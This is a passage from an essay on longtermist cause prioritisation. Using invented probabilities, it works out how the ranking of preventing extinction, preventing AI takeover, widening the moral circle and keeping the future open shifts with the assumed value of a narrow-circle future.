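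## One worked comparison: which assumptions change the order

The Forum's voters disagreed about several premises, so we can't tell from their votes how much each premise mattered. The small calculation below changes one premise at a time and holds the rest fixed. All its numbers are invented.

### The set-up

In this example, there is a 5% chance that intelligent life from Earth dies out this century, a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes over, and an 85% chance that humans keep directing the future. Of the human-directed futures, 30% have a wide moral circle, which includes animals and digital minds, and 70% have a narrow one. By default, whichever circle people have when advanced AI arrives becomes permanent. A future with a wide circle is worth 100, extinction and takeover are each worth 0, and a future with a narrow circle is worth *N*, which can vary.

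If people avoid the lock-in, they get one later chance to revise their moral circle. A narrow circle then widens with probability 0.5, and a wide one narrows with probability 0.1.

The average human-directed future is worth

$$h=0.3\times100+0.7N=30+0.7N$$

Each of the four aims moves probability from one outcome to another. Moving one percentage point has these effects:

| Route | Where the percentage point goes | Gain |
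|---|---|---|
| Extinction prevented | From extinction to the other outcomes, in proportion to their chances | 0.01 × (0.85/0.95) × *h* |
| Takeover prevented | From takeover to human-directed futures | 0.01 × *h* |
| Circle widened | From narrow futures to wide ones | 0.01 × (100 − *N*) |
| Future left open | From locked-in human-directed futures to open ones | 0.01 × (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1) × (100 − *N*) |

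Preventing extinction gains slightly less than preventing takeover, because a world that escapes a pandemic can still lose control to AI. The last formula subtracts the wide futures that decay from the narrow ones that improve, which gives 0.32. Leaving a future open therefore raises its chance of ending up wide from 30% to 62%.

Three values of *N* give three different rankings:

| Value of a narrow future | Extinction prevented | Takeover prevented | Circle widened | Future left open |
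|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| −50 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 1.50 | 0.48 |

### Whose premises these are

Bostrom's premises are closest to a value of 90. He suggested that good civilisations tend to converge. If so, people who start with a narrow moral circle lose little, and surviving the century is nearly all that matters.

A value of 5 fits MacAskill and Trammell's argument in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) that most futures we might survive into fall far short of the best. The average human-directed future in the example is worth 33.5, which is more optimistic than MacAskill's own estimate of 5–10. If only about 5% of human-directed futures had a wide circle, the average would be 10. Preventing takeover would then gain 0.10, and widening the circle would still gain 0.95.

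Maxipok is a poor guide here if it ignores the moral circle. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, as an illustration, counting an action as near-best if it achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact. If narrow futures are worth 5, preventing takeover achieves only 35% as much per percentage point as widening the circle. But a commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker version of Dichotomy, under which a narrow future worth 5 is itself a catastrophe, so Maxipok recommends widening the circle.

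With narrow futures worth −50, the average human-directed future is worth −5, which is close to the zero that Anthis expects. He also thinks that a given amount of energy could produce misery that outweighs the happiness it could have produced, which would push *N* lower. Someone with Gloor's priorities would probably put it lower still. (A negative average doesn't license harming anyone, for the reasons Gloor gives.)

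The order changes between the values in the table. Alignment beats widening the circle if a narrow future is worth more than about 41, and preventing extinction does too if it is worth more than about 45. If a narrow future is worth less than about −43, the average human-directed future is worse than extinction. Two people who agree about every probability will therefore choose different priorities if one thinks a narrow future is worth 50 and the other thinks it is worth 30.

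### If takeover or extinction isn't worth zero

If takeover is worth −20, perhaps because the AI creates a suffering workforce, and narrow futures are worth −50, preventing takeover replaces an outcome worth −20 with one worth −5 on average:

$$0.01\times(-5-(-20))=0.15$$

Alignment now does good even though the human future is bad. Preventing extinction becomes slightly worse, at −0.07, because some of the worlds it saves later have a takeover. This matches the ranking by Gloor, who supports careful alignment work but not other work to prevent extinction.

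The result depends on human control being less bad than AI takeover. Anthis cites a speculative breakdown by Brian Tomasik that weakly suggests the opposite, that aligned AI would cause more suffering in expectation than unaligned AI. If takeover were worth −2, preventing it would lose 0.03.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz pointed out that extinction may not be worth zero either. If narrow futures are worth −50, takeover is worth 0, and whatever replaces us is worth −10, preventing extinction gains 0.06.

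### How much the money can move

The results so far compare the gain from one percentage point on each cause, but a donor also needs to know how many points the money will buy. If narrow futures are worth 5, each point gains 0.95 for widening the moral circle and 0.335 for preventing takeover. Alignment therefore comes first if the same money buys more than 0.95/0.335, or about 2.8, times as many points there as it would for widening the circle.

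That ratio is modest, and even Anthis thinks alignment is a little more tractable. A critic argues in the comments on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* that wider concern would rarely be decisive. If so, a campaign might change many people's attitudes and still barely change the probability of a good outcome.

MacAskill and Trammell's guesses instead favor widening the moral circle. If lower tractability and greater neglectedness cancel out, as they suppose, equal spending solves about equal shares of the two problems. Narrow futures have a total probability of 59.5%, and takeover 10%. Solving 1% of each problem therefore cuts the probability of narrow futures by 0.595 percentage points, a gain of about 0.57, and that of takeover by 0.1 points, a gain of about 0.03. Widening the circle then does about 17 times as much good as preventing takeover.

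They also argue that the expected tractability of a barely explored field can't easily be very low, because the field might turn out to be fairly tractable. Suppose in the example that work on widening the moral circle moves either as many points per dollar as alignment or none. It comes first if the chance that it works is above about 35%. A small trial could be worth funding even if the chance is lower, since it would show whether the work succeeds.

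Tomasik published a forerunner of this comparison on Reducing Suffering. He imagines someone who wants to fill space with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If *P* is the chance that humans settle space and *u* is the share of influential people who want utilitronium, the expected value is roughly *Pu*. Raising either factor by 1% does the same good, so the best strategy is to work on whichever is easier to raise by a given percentage. He guesses that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to cut extinction risk by 0.1%, but could plausibly increase the number of supporters of utilitronium by 1–10%.

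His advantage comes from starting with very few supporters. If 50 million people already wanted utilitronium, persuading another 50,000 would raise the total by only 0.1%. A wide moral circle already has a 30% share in the example, so promoting it has much less of this advantage. If narrow futures are worth 5, a 1% relative increase in that share gains 0.24, while a 1% relative increase in the chance of human control, achieved by preventing takeover, gains 0.28.

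Tomasik has since partly retracted the essay because it encourages groups to compete when they would all do better by compromising. He still supports offering arguments that help people discover what they care about. Some sceptics would divide the estimated far-future effect of a change in today's values by ten, because much of the change may not last. The gain from a one-point shift would then fall from 0.95 to 0.095, well below the gain from alignment.

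### How progress on one aim changes the others

Survival is worth more if the future is better. If narrow futures are worth 5, increasing the share of wide futures from 30% to 60% raises the average value of a human-directed future from 33.5 to 62. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point then gains 0.55 instead of 0.30, and the same reduction in takeover risk gains 0.62 instead of 0.34.

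Reducing the risk of takeover also makes widening the moral circle more valuable, but the effect is weaker. Raising the wide share by one percentage point gains 0.81, because it matters only in the 85% of cases where humans stay in charge. Halving the risk of takeover would raise that gain to 0.86. Human control is already likely in the example and a wide circle isn't, so progress on the circle has far more room to increase the value of survival.

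Widening the circle can change whether survival is good. If narrow futures are worth −50, the average human-directed future has positive value once more than a third of futures are wide, so raising the share from 30% to 34% would be enough. At 60%, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would gain 0.36, instead of losing 0.04 as it does at 30%. Someone who doubts that humanity should spread through space could therefore support moral circle work now and work on survival later.

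Widening the circle and keeping the future open are partly substitutes. When narrow futures are worth 5, the gain from openness falls from 0.30 to 0.13 if 60% of futures are already wide, because there are fewer errors to correct and more good values to lose. Openness also lowers the value of widening the circle early. A future that starts wide has a 90% chance of ending wide, compared with 50% for one that starts narrow, so widening the circle early changes the final result only 40% of the time, and the gain from doing so falls from 0.95 to 0.38.

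If every human-directed future stayed open, preventing takeover would gain 0.64 and outrank widening the circle. This is close to Ord's case for reaching safety first. Anthis and Ord could agree that a narrow future is nearly worthless and still disagree about what to do now, because Anthis expects values to become fixed soon and Ord hopes to keep them open.

A single project may also change several probabilities at once. *Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk* points out that alignment research might change the relative likelihood of different futures in which we survive. With locked-in narrow futures worth 5, the gain from lowering the probability of takeover by one point would disappear if the same research shifted about 0.35 points of probability from wide futures to narrow ones, perhaps by helping a small group keep power. A shift of the same size towards wide futures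 would double the gain.

### When leaving the future open pays

Let *s* be the share of human-directed futures that start wide, *c* the chance that an open narrow future corrects itself, and *d* the chance that an open wide future decays. Openness improves the outcome only if

$$(1-s)\,c>s\,d$$

Openness is better when the share of narrow futures times the chance of correction exceeds the share of wide futures, *s*, times the chance of decay. In the example, 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.35 and 0.3 × 0.1 is only 0.03, so openness is clearly better. It can be better even when decay is likelier than correction. With *s* at 30%, a 10% chance of correction and a 20% chance of decay, openness would still be better, because there are more than twice as many narrow futures as wide ones. With the original chances and *s* at 90%, openness would be worse, since 0.1 × 0.5 is less than 0.9 × 0.1. The break-even value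 of *s* is about 83%.

The condition is the same however bad narrow futures are, as long as they are worse than wide ones. How bad they are affects only the size of the gain or loss from openness.

Anthis objected that valuing openness assumes later people will choose well, and the condition shows how much of that optimism is necessary. It also shows why lock-in looks attractive to people who feel sure of their values, since they are likely to estimate *s* as high. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warns that permanently adopting today's best guesses could lock in errors we can't yet see. If a third of the apparently wide futures are really narrow because of such errors, *s* falls to 20% and the gain from openness rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

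The comparison so far assumes that keeping the future open is safe. If it also creates a chance of losing everything, the acceptable risk depends heavily on *N*. When narrow futures are worth 5, openness raises the average from 33.5 to 63.9, so it is worth choosing unless the added risk exceeds about 48%. When they are worth 90, openness raises the average only from 93 to 96.2, so an added risk of 4% is too much.

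### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that extinction risk is unrelated to people's values, but MacAskill and Trammell's argument about badly run worlds is a reason to think the two are related. Suppose that only 10% of the worlds that need saving from extinction would go on to have a wide moral circle, instead of 30%. With narrow futures worth 5, the gain from preventing a percentage point of extinction risk falls from 0.30 to 0.13.

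Lock-in is also a matter of degree. Values might become permanent in one country and not another, or last for a million years and then change. Giving lock-in a probability partly allows for this, and for the doubts about persistence in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* With narrow futures worth 5, widening the circle beats alignment only if the default chance of lock-in is above about 30%.

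Moral uncertainty is harder to include. Suppose someone is unsure whether a narrow future is worth 90 or 5. If they are unsure because they don't know how a narrow-minded society would treat its digital workers, they can average the two rows of the table, weighted by probability, and alignment comes first if the probability of 90 is above about 43%. If they are unsure whether digital minds matter morally, the two values belong to different moral theories and may not share a scale. If a unit of value on the theory that gives 5 matters ten times as much as a unit on the other, the threshold rises to about 88%.
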